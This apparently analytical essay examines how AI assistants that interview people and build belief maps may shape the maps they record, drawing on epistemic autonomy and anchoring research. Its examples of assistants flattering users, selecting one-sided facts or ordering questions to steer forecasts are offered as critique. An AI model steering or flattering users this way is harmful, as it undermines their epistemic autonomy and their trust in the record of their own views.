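# Who shapes the belief map when AI helps people formalize their worldview

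## What a belief map is and how an AI assistant builds one

A belief map is a written record of what a person believes about some subject, split into separate statements, with links between the statements and often a probability on each. A link shows whether one statement supports another, conflicts with it, or names its cause. In Levine's example, from a discussion of how members of a group trade opinions, one member believes "We need more young members" and also "We should have more impact on youth issues", and a reason connects the two. Together with the member's other opinions and reasons, these form a network that belongs to that one person.

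Researchers have drawn belief maps for decades, usually by hand and often with a trained interviewer present. An AI assistant built on a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, can now do most of that work. It can interview the person, write out the statements, link them, show her the map for approval and suggest changes where the map contradicts itself. Each of these steps involves choices, and it matters which ones the person made, because the finished map is supposed to hold her own views and she may go on to rely on it.

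### Credence, conditional probability and coherence

A credence is how probable a person thinks a statement is, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Someone with a credence of 0.7 in rain tomorrow expects rain but would not be very surprised by a dry day.

A conditional probability is the probability of one statement on the supposition that another is true. A football fan may think it very likely, say 0.9, that the match will be cancelled if it rains, and still think a cancellation unlikely, because she expects sun. The usual notation is P(B | A), read "the probability of B given A", and the definition is a ratio:

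P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

Belief maps usually show plain credences on the statements and conditional probabilities on the links between them. In *Ergo*, a paper first presented in 1990, Beinlich and Herskovits (2013) suggest reading a conditional probability as a rule of the form "if A, then B, with a given probability."

Coherence is the agreement of a set of beliefs with logic and the rules of probability. A person who gives 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain is incoherent, because the two numbers have to add up to 1. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed that a person's probabilities are coherent if and only if nobody can "Dutch-book" her, which means putting together a set of bets that she considers fair but that lose her money whatever happens. In the rain case, she would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains and 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it stays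 dry, so she would spend $1.20 and collect $1.00 either way. *Revealed Rationality* (2026), a paper on testing AI models, uses de Finetti's result as its simplest test of a model's probabilities. It also warns that passing the test doesn't guarantee good judgment, since someone can be coherent about the weather and still be wrong about it every day.

Now take a user who talks to an assistant about work and AI, and who gives three numbers in the course of the conversation.

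| Statement | Her number |
|---|---|
| A: AI will do most office work within ten years | 0.9 |
| B given A: if that happens, unemployment in her country will exceed 15 per cent by then | 0.8 |
| B: unemployment in her country will exceed 15 per cent by then | 0.3 |

No coherent set of probabilities contains all three numbers, though each sounds sensible by itself. She may well have given them many minutes apart.

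### Hand-built maps, and why people want AI to help

Beinlich and Herskovits wrote their program, Ergo, to make it easier to build Bayesian belief networks. In these diagrams each node is a variable, arrows show which variables depend on which, and conditional probabilities show how strongly. The aim then was mostly to get experts' knowledge into computer systems. Later tools focus on the reasoning of the people who draw the diagrams. *BARD* (2020) presents software for groups of analysts, who see each variable as a box on a canvas and draw the arrows themselves. The program moves the boxes so that they don't overlap. Analysts record their own judgments before they see anyone else's, and a human facilitator oversees the process. Leising, Grenke and Cramer (2023), in *Visual Argument Structure Tool (VAST) Version 1.0*, offer a system for drawing the parts of an argument in one picture. In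 *Belief Miner* (2024), members of the public build small causal networks and can reverse any arrow they think is wrong. The method then combines the small networks into a large one.

Even hand-built tools sometimes supply part of a belief map's content. *A Practical Tool for Mapping and Quantifying Belief Networks* introduces Influence Engine, a browser program with two modes. In one, users type in explicit probabilities. In the other, they only label an influence "weak", "moderate" or "strong", and the program turns the label into a rough estimate. The program's maker asks readers whether these simplifications are "reasonable or dangerously misleading", a fair question about any tool that turns words into numbers.

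Drawing a map this way takes patience, and most people have never had a facilitator to help them. An AI interviewer appeals partly because it is cheap and always available. Some funders have larger hopes. In 2025 the Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* offered researchers and builders twelve weeks of support and a stipend of $25,000 to $50,000 to work on AI tools that help people make sense of complex situations and coordinate. The foundation worried that leaders facing fast change might misread their situation and lead the world into catastrophe. It thought better tools might help people "make decisions they stand behind".

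Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) includes a proposal closer to a belief map. "Reflection scaffolding" would be a Socratic coach that helps people work through tricky situations and understand themselves better. Goldhaber, in *A Knowledge Commons for the 21st Century*, sorts the wider field into layers for gathering information, structuring it into claims and evidence, and assessing it. A belief-mapping assistant works mainly on the structuring layer, for one person's opinions.

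Enthusiasm for these tools comes with a doubt about bias, which their builders share. A reader commented on an article in Forethought's newsletter that some of the tools depend heavily on whether people trust the models "not to be subtly biased". The reply was that trust does matter, that a lack of it may still be holding back some applications, and that developers would partly find out as they went.

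### The five steps

Elicitation means drawing out a person's beliefs or values with structured questions, and the elicitor is whoever asks the questions and records the answers. When an AI assistant is the elicitor, it works in five steps.

**Asking.** Someone has to choose the topic, the opening question and the follow-ups. Typically a designer writes the outline in advance, the model words the follow-ups during the conversation, and the person decides only what to answer. Consider, a conversation program from the University of Oxford, lets users choose their topic, but only from a list that an earlier study produced. The questions the assistant doesn't ask also affect the map. The user in the example gave two numbers about unemployment because the assistant asked her two questions about it. If it had not asked for her plain credence in B, her map would contain no conflict, even though her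 opinions would be the same.

**Extracting statements.** People talk loosely, so the assistant has to turn what they say into clear statements for the map. Suppose a user said that computers would be doing pretty much everything in her office before her children finished school. To turn this into "AI will do most office work within ten years", the assistant has to generalize from her office to all office work, change "pretty much everything" to "most", and replace the time until her children finish school with ten years. She can correct any of these changes if the assistant shows her the statement and she notices them. Some systems infer beliefs without a conversation. Papakonstantinou, Zhiteneva and colleagues, in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Belief Inference*, trained a version of GPT-4o to infer belief structures from social media data and checked its output against human annotations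 and survey answers. This is efficient for studying whole populations, but it is a weaker basis for mapping one person's worldview, because people choose what to show others in their posts and the system asks no follow-up questions.

**Linking.** This step determines which statements connect, in which direction, in what sense and how strongly. An arrow from "office automation" to "unemployment" could mean that automation would cause unemployment, or only that news of automation would be a reason to expect unemployment. In BARD and Belief Miner, the person draws the arrows. An AI assistant can leave that to her, suggest links for her to accept, or draw them all itself.

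The assistant writes a **read-back summary**, which restates what the user believes, and asks her whether it is accurate. The assistant chooses the words and what to leave out, and the user can accept, edit or reject the summary. The Cosmos Institute's *Radical ethical disagreement, latent reasoning, replication crises, and more* describes Consider, in which the model asks clarifying questions about the user's opinion, works with her on a summary, and then argues the opposite side for ten minutes.

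Human interviewers have sometimes taken far more care with this step. In *Combining Cognitive Mapping and indigenous knowledge to improve food environments*, a study of poor nutrition in a region of New Zealand, one interviewer drew each person's map during the conversation and used it to check interpretations on the spot. A researcher who had not been present then built another map from the recording alone. The first author reconciled the two versions and emailed the draft to the interviewee, who could change any part of it in a follow-up interview of 20 to 30 minutes. The independent map can expose a misreading that both the interviewer and the interviewee missed. A chatbot that summarises its own notes lacks this check unless a designer adds one.

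**Proposing repairs.** A repair is a change to one or more beliefs on the map that removes a contradiction. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026), a survey of logicians' formal theory of such changes, describes three basic operations. Expansion adds a belief and removes nothing. Contraction removes beliefs to restore consistency. Revision adds a new belief and removes whatever conflicts with it. If the map includes credences, a repair can also change one of those numbers, and in the unemployment example any of the three could change. The assistant chooses which change to propose, and the user decides whether to accept it.

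The first experiment in *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?* (2025) found that people left to themselves have a strong tendency to make up an explanation that lets the new information fit instead. Such an explanation adds something new to the map, which a tool that only offers to adjust numbers would miss. Some existing tools don't offer repairs at all. *SageMap*, a small program that uses GPT-4o to extract beliefs from a user's journal, is advertised as detecting contradictions between them, but it leaves the user to reflect on what it finds.

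### Two systems with different divisions of labour

In the *Visual Network tool*, a language model guides a semi-structured interview (one with a planned outline and free follow-ups) about the participant's beliefs and behaviour on a given issue. The model then extracts statements that summarise what the participant said. The participant evaluates these statements, arranges them on a visual canvas, and draws supporting and conflicting relations between them. The developers tested the tool in a study of meat-eating with two rounds of measurement. Participants rated the experience positively, and their maps were reasonably stable from one round to the next. A survey of scientists by the Complexity Science Hub (2026), a research institute in Vienna, also begins with a chatbot interview and then has people map their own beliefs in a visual interface, which takes about 25 minutes in total.

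In this design, the model proposes the wording of each statement and the participant judges it, but she builds the structure herself. She also decides what counts as a contradiction, so if she sees no conflict between two of her statements, she draws none.

Li, Mo and colleagues (2025) leave much more of the work to the AI in *HugAgent*, and they have a different purpose. HugAgent is a benchmark, a standard test for AI models, that measures whether a model can predict what a particular person believes and how she would respond to new information. The team recruited more than 120 people and kept 54 after quality checks. Participants filled in questionnaires about healthcare, surveillance cameras or housing density, and a chatbot interviewed them, collecting 8 to 20 question-and-answer pairs. The model turns the interview into a causal graph, in which each node is a concept and each arrow is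 a belief that one concept influences another.

The graph starts with a single node, the person's stance, for instance her support for surveillance cameras. After each answer the program looks for noun phrases and for wording that suggests a cause. A new concept first waits in a queue as a candidate. It becomes a proper node once it passes a threshold, such as how often she has mentioned it or how confident she sounded, and the most important nodes become "anchors" that later questions revolve around. Until there are three anchors the chatbot sticks to exploratory prompts ("Tell me more about public safety"). Then it switches for good to a ranked list of question types:

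1. how an unconnected anchor affects the person's stance
2. what influences an anchor
3. how strong an existing link is, and whether it is positive or negative
4. whether anything important is still missing

So the graph both records the interview and determines what the program asks next. The program asks more questions about a concept it promotes early, and that concept gains more links as a result. It may never return to a remark that falls short of the threshold.

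The numbers on the links come from a formula. Li and colleagues estimate the probability attached to an arrow from concept i to concept j as

P(j | i) = σ(w₁ · s_causal + w₂ · s_linguistic + w₃ · s_motif)

Here σ is the logistic function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the w's are weights. The first score reflects how explicitly the person used causal language. The next measures the model's confidence in the structure it inferred from the answer. The last, s_motif, is higher when the link resembles patterns of reasoning the system has encountered before.

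That last term brings in something the person never said. Suppose, for illustration, that the wording of each of two links adds 0.5 to its sum. If the pattern term adds nothing to the first, its probability is 0.62. If the second fits a familiar pattern and the term adds 1, its probability is 0.82. An unusual thinker and a conventional one could therefore speak with equal conviction and end up with different numbers. This may be a sensible way to deal with vague answers in a benchmark, but it would be harder to defend in a tool presented as showing people their own beliefs.

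HugAgent does keep good provenance, linking every node and arrow on the map to the answers that support it. But paid outside annotators score the graphs by assigning a confidence to each node and arrow, and the interview loop has no repair step or stage where the participant can redraw any part of the map.

Li and colleagues warn that open-ended interviews can collapse into shallow reactions, but that "excessive scaffolding may overwrite individual reasoning". They add that participants may simplify or revise their explanations while giving them. They also forbid using the benchmark to change people's beliefs.

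The woman with the unemployment forecast would end up with different maps in the two systems. In the Visual Network tool, a link between office automation and unemployment would exist only if she drew it. HugAgent would draw the arrow for her and give it a number that depended on how she phrased her answer and how familiar her reasoning looked.

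## Epistemic autonomy and what counts as steering

When two tools give the same woman different maps, the tools have affected what her map contains. That alone is no reason to object, since teachers and atlases also affect what people believe, and most people are glad of it. Anyone who objects needs a way to tell welcome influence from unwelcome influence. Philosophers have worked on much the same problem under the name of epistemic autonomy, which means governing one's beliefs by one's own assessment of reasons.

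Steering is influence that works against epistemic autonomy. A tool steers a user when one of its features changes her conclusions without giving her any evidence or argument for the change. The feature could be a default answer, the order of the questions, a flattering tone, or the rule for selecting which facts she sees.

### Autonomy and self-sufficiency

The old picture of the autonomous thinker as someone who relies on nobody doesn't help in judging tools, because by that standard an assistant would violate a user's autonomy by telling her last month's unemployment rate. Matheson and Lougheed, in their *Introduction* to a collection on epistemic autonomy, quote Elizabeth Fricker's description of such a person, who "takes no one else's word for anything". Fricker thinks that a human being who tried this would have to be paranoid, severely lacking in cognitive ability or deeply incoherent.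 Zagzebski (2007), in *Ethical and epistemic egoism and the ideal of autonomy*, distinguished three degrees of this self-reliance and argued that all three are incoherent.

Matheson, in *The Virtue of Epistemic Autonomy*, defines autonomy as a character trait. The autonomous person judges well when to rely on her own thinking and when to rely on other people's, inquires accordingly, and does so because she cares about the truth. Matheson places this trait between two extremes. The Maverick refuses to take anyone's word for anything, and so knows little and gets a lot wrong. The Codependent defers to others on nearly everything, including whom to defer to.

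The definition is about inquiry because people have little direct control over what they believe. They can decide how to look into a question but not what they will find convincing. *Epistemic Autonomy and the Shaping of Our Epistemic Lives* (Kawall, 2024) also extends autonomy to the choice of topics and methods. This makes an AI interviewer a more delicate case than an encyclopedia, because an assistant that picks the topic and every follow-up has taken over part of the user's inquiry, even if she believes every statement on the finished map. She may have handed that part over sensibly, as a patient does when she lets a doctor lead the questions.

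Zagzebski's positive account (2013) describes autonomy as self-direction in acquiring and keeping beliefs. The autonomous person reflects conscientiously, tries to resolve conflicts among her beliefs, and defers when she judges that someone else is more likely to find the truth. Matheson thinks this sets too low a standard, because people can do their best and still judge badly. Suppose a user carefully reads and approves every line of her map but never suspects that the order of the questions affected her answers. On Zagzebski's account she has done her part, but outside interference can still impede her autonomy, so the tool may be at fault. Matheson's account also requires her to have judged well how much to rely on the assistant, which she may not have done.

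Matheson distinguishes epistemic autonomy as a character trait from epistemic autonomy as a right to inquire without interference. Steering mainly threatens the right, since a tool can interfere with even an excellent thinker. The trait can be missing without any steering, as when a careless thinker leaves her whole worldview to a tool.

None of these later accounts rules out relying on an assistant. Matheson and Lougheed quote Thomas Scanlon's 1972 view that an autonomous person may rely on the judgment of others if she is prepared to give independent reasons for thinking it likely to be correct. "The assistant told me" can pass this test if she has grounds for thinking the assistant reliable on the point. In their October 2026 book *How We Govern Our Minds Through Others*, Carter and Levy go further and argue that autonomy worth valuing requires dependence on other people and on tools.

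### Where a belief came from

A user's endorsement of a belief doesn't settle whether she holds it autonomously. Robert Roberts and Jay Wood come close to saying it does. They hold that autonomous people follow intellectual principles they have made their own and resist alien ones. Matheson objects with a case from the philosopher Marina Oshana. Harriet is a homemaker who is content to be subservient, because the society around her has taught her that she is inferior to her husband. She has made the principle her own, but she still isn't autonomous, because of how she came to hold it.

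In *Epistemic Autonomy and Externalism*, Carter builds a theory on the history of a belief, starting from a thought experiment of Keith Lehrer's. A surgeon secretly implants a tiny thermometer in Mr. Truetemp's head, along with a device that makes him believe whatever temperature the thermometer reads. He thinks it is 104 degrees, and it is. Most philosophers deny that he knows this. One natural explanation is that he has no reason for his belief, so Carter imagines a better device that also makes him believe a good reason and base his belief on it. A still better one rewires his mind so that the new disposition fits with his others. Carter thinks Truetemp still doesn't know the temperature, because in every version the belief bypassed his own use of his faculties.

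Paying for the operation wouldn't have turned Truetemp's beliefs about the temperature into knowledge. A driver who chooses to take hallucinogens is to blame for the crash that follows, but choosing a process doesn't make its output knowledge. Likewise, a user's consent to an AI interview may make her responsible for using the tool, but it gives her no better grounds for the beliefs she leaves with.

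In a review of Carter's 2022 book *Autonomous knowledge*, Tweedt explains that Carter's full definition adds another condition. A belief lacks autonomy only if it came about in a way that bypassed or pre-empted the person's abilities and, as a result, she can't easily give it up. Tweedt objects that a sophisticated device could make Truetemp drop his temperature beliefs whenever he met strong counterevidence. Those beliefs would then count as autonomous, which Carter denies elsewhere in the book.

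By this definition, hardly any belief on a steered map would lack autonomy. A user who answers a slanted series of questions still uses her own memory and judgment, and she can usually change her mind a week later without much effort. If steering is objectionable, it must be for a milder reason. *Intellectual autonomy, epistemic dependence and cognitive enhancement* (Carter, 2017) suggests that people may hand over mental tasks to others and to tools only as long as they keep their capacity for self-direction. One example is a visitor to a new town who picks an activity from five options on a review site, then follows an auto-completed suggestion to find out more. She takes her new beliefs to reflect her own interests, though menus she didn't choose largely shaped them. Self-direction can be lost by degrees, and one slanted question may reduce a user's only slightly.

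### Informing, arguing, nudging and manipulating

An assistant informs a user by giving her evidence, argues by giving her reasons that connect evidence to a conclusion, and corrects her by pointing out a mistake and showing why it is one. In each case, she can examine what the assistant offers and reject it. The assistant can argue hard for a conclusion without steering her, as long as the arguments are what persuade her.

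Nudging means changing how options are presented so that people tend to choose differently, without removing any option. A credence slider that starts at 0.8 is a nudge, and it steers if users finish nearer to 0.8 because of it. A reminder to look at the evidence again is also a nudge, but it needn't steer, because any change that follows can come from the evidence. Steering can happen without the intent to bypass someone's judgment that manipulation usually implies. For example, the designer may have started the slider at 0.8 because it looked tidy there.

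Steering can bring people closer to the truth. Matheson and Lougheed discuss a juror, Sally, who never sees some of the evidence in her case because the judge has ruled it unduly prejudicial. The ruling limits her autonomy and may well bring her closer to the right verdict. Philosophers use the term epistemic paternalism for controlling what evidence someone gets in order to improve her chances of reaching the truth. An AI assistant could do the same, and its users' forecasts might improve. But the rules of evidence are public and lawyers argue over them in open court, whereas users seldom see an assistant's plan for the interview. A belief map is also supposed to record what the user thinks, and a more accurate forecast from elsewhere doesn't do that.

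### Four assistants

The woman with the unemployment forecast gave a probability of 0.9 to AI doing most office work (A), 0.3 to unemployment above 15 per cent (B), and 0.8 to B given A. Four assistants respond to her in different ways.

The first points out that her numbers are inconsistent. The chance of A and B together is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and B can't be less likely than A and B together, so 0.3 is too low for B given her other two numbers. She can check this herself, which makes it a correction. But the arithmetic doesn't show which number is wrong. She could raise B to at least 0.72, lower A to 0.375 or less, or lower the conditional probability to a third or less. If the assistant tells her only that her unemployment figure should be at least 0.72, it has chosen one of these fixes without support from the arithmetic. If she then changes B because that was the number the assistant mentioned,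 the assistant has steered her.

Suppose the second assistant tells her that unemployment in her country has not gone above 12 per cent in fifty years, and she lowers her 0.8 to 0.5. She has responded to evidence. The case is harder if the assistant has ten relevant facts, five for raising her number and five for lowering it, and shows her only the five for lowering it. Each fact informs her, but the rule that selected them gives her no reason to lower her number. The steering is the difference between what she concludes from those five facts and what she would have concluded from all ten. So the definition has to cover a tool's features, including its rules for selecting facts, as well as single messages.

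The third assistant asks several questions about jobs that software has already replaced before asking for her forecast. Weber and Johnson's *Constructing Preferences from Memory* suggests how this could work. People answer by putting a series of queries to their memory, and what they recall first interferes with what they might have recalled later. Someone selling a house thinks first of its good features, while a buyer may start with the drawbacks. The user will therefore have reasons for her forecast, possibly all good ones, so the question order can look like helpful reminding. We can test this by imagining the interview in reverse, with questions about newly created jobs at the start. If her forecast would then have been lower, nothing she knows justifies the gap, because she knows the same things in both interviews.

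The fourth assistant flatters her first answer: what a perceptive estimate. Praise can be evidence. If a good forecaster praises only estimates that are well supported, the praise says something about the estimate. In terms of probability, what matters is the ratio

P(praise | the estimate is good) / P(praise | the estimate is bad)

A flatterer praises everything, so the ratio is 1 and the praise should leave her confidence unchanged. If it makes her more confident, it has steered her. Flattery can also steer her without any visible change, by keeping her from a second look that would have led her to revise the number. Comparing her last answer with her first would miss this case, so "change" has to mean a difference from what she would have concluded without the feature.

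### Whether there was a belief to steer

These tests assume that she would have reached some conclusion of her own. Many people have never estimated the unemployment rate ten years from now, so it isn't obvious what view a tool could be moving them away from.

Decision researchers met this problem while trying to measure what people want. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that people sometimes choose option A over option B yet rate B higher on a numerical scale. No single fixed ranking could produce both answers. According to Weber and Johnson, by the early 1990s researchers were studying cases in which a preference might not exist until someone asked for it. Baruch Fischhoff titled a 1991 paper "Value elicitation: is there anything in there?", and Slovic wrote in 1995 about the construction of preference. In *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, Payne, Bettman and Schkade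 (1999) concluded that measuring preferences is more like architecture than archaeology. The interviewer helps build a set of values rather than uncovering a finished one, so the work needs what they call a "building code", a set of guidelines for doing it well.

Weber and Johnson take a position between the two. They think people construct preferences from memory, so a preference is neither new each time nor fixed. Memory changes with use, so asking about a preference can alter it. In consumer research they cite, answering a single question about plans to buy a computer raised purchases by about a third over the following months. An interview could similarly change a user's views before the assistant has proposed anything.

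Other researchers replied that some values are stable. In *The Synthesis of Preference*, Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift (2008) respond to a paper by the marketing scholar Itamar Simonson, who argued that the field had overstated how much people construct their preferences when choosing, often by designing experiments to produce that result. They agree with him that people bring lasting dispositions to a choice. A child who has never eaten chocolate may still have a taste for sweet things, and will prefer chocolate to broccoli on first trying both. They add that some famous context effects depend on stable preferences. For example, shops can make a product more popular by placing a clearly worse version beside it, but this works only on customers who can already tell which is worse. They concede that it is hard to test whether any particular choice came from a disposition or from the situation.

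One way to combine the two views is a formula that Amos Tversky and Simonson published in 1993:

V(x, S) = v(x) + θ · g(x, S)

V is the value a person puts on option x in situation S. The first term, v(x), is the part that doesn't depend on the situation. The second, g(x, S), is what the situation adds, and θ is its weight. If θ is zero, the interviewer is only uncovering values the person already has, and the larger θ gets, the more she is helping to construct them.

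The same issue has now reached the training of AI models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers ask people to compare or rate a model's answers and then train the model towards what the raters prefer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many of these ratings may not record a preference at all. They sort responses into four kinds:

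- **Non-attitudes** have no opinion behind them, as when someone gives wildly different scores to a routine greeting.
- **Constructed preferences** draw on real considerations but vary with which ones come to mind.
- **Measurement artifacts** come from faults in the task.
- **Genuine preferences** tend to hold steady over time and across equivalent wordings, to predict what the person does, and to fit with her related attitudes.

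When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the raters with the most inconsistent answers, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6 per cent of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Verdicts evidently depend a great deal on whose ratings count. The result doesn't prove that the remaining raters had genuine preferences, and Ghafouri and colleagues point out that consistency tests can miss differences in interpretation. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will answer consistently, but will be answering a different question from a rater who takes it to mean "emotionally supportive". A belief map has the same weakness if one user takes "most office work" to mean most jobs and another takes it to mean most tasks.

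### From preferences to factual beliefs

Most of this research is about preferences, while a belief map consists largely of claims about the world. The psychology seems to apply fairly well to these claims too. Weber and Johnson treat a preference as a prediction of how one will like something, and people also draw on memory for other kinds of predictions. Ghafouri and colleagues also cite a 1964 study of political opinion in which Philip Converse found that people asked the same question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers.

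The idea that there may be nothing to get right doesn't carry over to forecasts. Unemployment will exceed 15 per cent or it won't, and even today the woman's evidence supports some forecasts better than others. Matheson makes a useful comparison with evidentialism, the view that people should believe what their evidence supports. The rule is the same for everybody, but what a person should believe under it depends on the evidence she has. So even if the woman had no forecast until the assistant asked for one, her evidence gives her grounds to reject a number that came from a slider.

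Users have less protection against being steered on the map's statements of value than on its statements of fact, because later data can't reveal a mistake about values. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Epistemic Autonomy*, the website of a research project shared with the University of Glasgow, says that deferring to others about facts seems much less problematic than deferring about values. Its example is that someone can reasonably believe vaccines are safe because an expert said so, but it would be odd to decide on the same grounds that the community matters more than individual welfare.

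### Is the elicitor part author of every map?

The research on construction invites an argument that, if it works, looks bad for every tool of this kind:

1. The procedure for drawing out people's answers partly builds those answers.
2. The elicitor chooses the procedure.
3. No procedure is neutral.
4. So the elicitor is part author of every map.

The first premise is true of many answers, but not all. Whether a user believes in God, or thinks smoking causes cancer, probably doesn't depend much on how an assistant asks. Credences and the strengths of links depend on it more, because few people have worked them out beforehand. A belief map adds these to ordinary conversation, so the premise applies best to the answers where it is most damaging.

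As for the second premise, the designer, the model and sometimes the user share the choice of wording, and possibly none of them has considered how it affects the answers.

The third premise is ambiguous. Every interview has to start somewhere, and Carter, citing the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, accepts that many choices can't avoid having a frame. But a frame may not change the answer. If a user would say the same thing under any reasonable procedure, those procedures are all neutral for that belief. Randomizing the question order can also cancel a tilt across a large group, although each user still gets one particular order.

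The elicitor is therefore partly the author of only those parts of a belief map that would have come out differently under another reasonable procedure. We can find out how much of the map that is only by measuring it.

Even this narrower conclusion doesn't make all influence a violation of autonomy, because someone can become part author of another person's beliefs by asking good questions. Matheson, following the philosopher Heidi Grasswick, points out that people learn to reason from others and often reason better when they have to answer to them. An assistant that asks a user what would change her mind has shaped her map, but it may also have helped her govern her beliefs better than she would have alone. Even if some influence is unavoidable, designers can still choose an empty box over a slider that starts at 0.8. Carter adds that the frames in technology deserve special attention because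 they serve other people's purposes, which may include deliberate manipulation.

That leaves the missing "true belief". If nothing settled was there before the interview, it seems that nobody can say how far the tool moved the user from it. A comparison between two versions of the tool gets round the problem. Suppose designers assign users at random to an interview that begins with lost jobs or one that begins with new jobs, and keep everything else the same, including the facts on offer. If the average forecast is 0.6 in one group and 0.4 in the other, and the groups are large enough to rule out chance, then the order of the questions produced the gap of 0.2 and no evidence accounts for it. Tversky and Simonson's formula is about the value of options, but it shows why this works. For two situations S₁ and S₂, subtraction gives

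V(x, S₁) − V(x, S₂) = θ · [g(x, S₁) − g(x, S₂)]

The stable part, v(x), drops out of the comparison, so we don't need to know what it was or assume that there was much of it. But the comparison doesn't show which version is better. Both may push users the same way relative to some third version, and users who moved in opposite directions can cancel out in an average.

### Belief offloading

A comparison at the end of a session also misses what happens later, when people keep their new beliefs and build on them. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, set three conditions for what they call belief offloading:

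1. **Uptake.** The person comes to believe something at least partly because of how an AI system framed it, put it together or recommended it.
2. **Formation.** She reasons from the belief or acts on it.
3. **Integration.** The belief lasts, and her later reasoning and actions stay in line with what the system originally said.

Guingrich and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a chatbot how to raise an issue with her romantic partner. The chatbot helps with the phrasing but also suggests that the partner's behaviour was inconsiderate. The user comes to believe that her partner doesn't respect her, starts an argument because of it, and lets the belief guide later decisions about the relationship. Help with the phrasing alone would have been ordinary cognitive offloading, like saving a password on a computer. They also distinguish offloading from delegation, where a person asks for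 research but makes the decision herself.

The paper's definition requires all three conditions, but the paper later says the first two may be enough. The third is probably best read as a measure of how deep the offloading goes. The paper is conceptual and does not estimate how often any of this happens.

Offloading and steering overlap, but either can occur without the other. A user who hears a good argument from an assistant, accepts it and acts on it for years appears to meet all three conditions for offloading, though nothing has steered her. A slanted question can change a user's forecast tonight but have no effect by next month, which is steering without integration. A belief map makes it easier for offloading and steering to occur together because people keep the map. If the woman opens hers in six months to remind herself what she thinks, she may mistake a number that resulted from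 the order of the questions for her considered judgment. If that belief is linked to many others, they may shift to fit it.

### Serving the present self or the earlier one

She may also open the map and disagree with it. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon*, calls this difficulty the Anchoring Problem and discusses it for personalized AI advisors, which are meant to help people live by their own values rather than a built-in creed. (The name is unrelated to the anchors in HugAgent and to anchoring in psychology, where a starting number pulls later estimates towards it.) An advisor can "drop anchor" and hold the user to the values she started with, or it can "chase the horizon" and follow whatever she says now.

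Lang imagines an advisor that keeps two models of its user, one of who she is and one of who she wants to be, and gives advice meant to narrow the gap. A lapsed vegetarian asks whether to eat the meat that a generous host has offered her. The advisor mentions her hope of giving up meat, and she replies that this isn't who she is. The models may have been wrong from the start, she may have changed since, or she may still hold the value and be making excuses. "I never believed that" points to the first explanation and "I no longer believe that" to the second, but someone making excuses can say either.

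Lang's answer is "co-reasoning", in which the advisor and the user owe each other reasons. The advisor can't veto a change, but it can ask for more explanation when a change is large, sudden and poorly motivated, and it has to explain its own doubts in return. By default it supports the values the user has endorsed on reflection, though the user can challenge them.

This seems sensible for someone who wants help keeping to a diet, but it causes a problem in a belief map. If the assistant asks for reasons whenever the user departs from her old map and never when she agrees with it, revising her beliefs takes more effort than keeping them. That extra effort is no evidence that the old beliefs were right, so if it stops her, the tool has steered her back to her first map, which the first interview partly built. It would be fairer to ask in both cases what supports the belief now.

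That question often resolves the dilemma for factual beliefs. If the woman gave high unemployment a probability of 0.3 in spring and gives it 0.5 in autumn, the assistant can ask what she has learned since, and she may be able to cite new figures. The vegetarian may have no such evidence, so the assistant has little to rely on besides what she says about herself.

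## How the wording and order of questions change the answers

A person who has never thought about unemployment ten years from now needs a starting point for her forecast, and a number in the question is a convenient one. Psychologists call such a number an anchor, and anchoring is the tendency for estimates to end up too close to it. A belief-mapping assistant supplies an anchor whenever it mentions a figure, shows a default answer or asks about a threshold such as "above 15 per cent".

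Tversky and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman made anchoring famous in 1974. In one experiment, they gave people five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8. The median answer was 2,250 among people who saw the sequence in descending order, starting with 8 × 7 × 6, and 512 among those who saw it in ascending order. The right answer is 40,320. Presumably both groups multiplied the first few numbers and guessed upwards from there, but not far enough. In another experiment, a wheel of fortune produced a random number before people estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. Their estimates leaned towards that number.

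### Why a number might pull an estimate

Tversky and Kahneman's own explanation was **insufficient adjustment**. People start at the anchor and move away from it only until they reach a value that seems plausible, so they stop near the top of the plausible range when the anchor is high and near the bottom when it is low.

A later theory is that the number prompts selective recall. A question about whether unemployment could reach 25 per cent brings recessions and closed factories to mind, much as a series of questions about lost jobs would. A third possibility is that people treat the number as a hint, assuming that whoever asked had a reason for picking 25 rather than 5.

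If insufficient adjustment explains anchoring, people in a hurry should stay closer to the anchor. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, ran four preregistered studies with 898 people and found no such effect. In the first, participants estimated the lengths of rivers after learning that the true length was above or below some figure. Their estimates averaged 1,567 km more with high anchors than with low ones, for rivers of about the same average length, but a deadline didn't widen that gap. The test is imperfect, because people with the deadline answered in about half the time but didn't report feeling more hurried. The case for selective recall is weaker still, since Röseler and colleagues think earlier experiments refuted it.

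The hint theory can't explain the multiplication experiment, where nobody suggested a number, but it fits much of the evidence on which anchors affect people's answers. It also matters for judging an assistant, because a user who takes a number as a hint is at least reasoning about evidence, though she may be wrong about why the assistant chose it.

### Which numbers have an effect

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, by Schley and Weingarten, collected 2,601 measurements of anchoring. The average effect was about 0.8 standard deviations, large by the standards of psychology, and it stayed large after they corrected for journals' preference for positive results. The effect was smaller or absent when the anchor was random, was a different kind of quantity from the one being estimated, or was a number people merely happened to see. *Anchoring in economics* pooled 53 studies of the prices people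 would pay or accept and found a moderate effect, smaller than the early experiments had suggested.

The weakest results are for numbers that merely happen to be in people's surroundings. FORRT's *Incidental environmental anchors*, an entry in an online record of replications, covers an experiment in which such a number seemed to change people's sales estimates. The original effect was 0.30 standard deviations, but a large replication in 2018 found an effect of 0.04. In 2020, another team also found no reliable effect of incidental numbers, but found strong anchoring when people had to think about the number explicitly.

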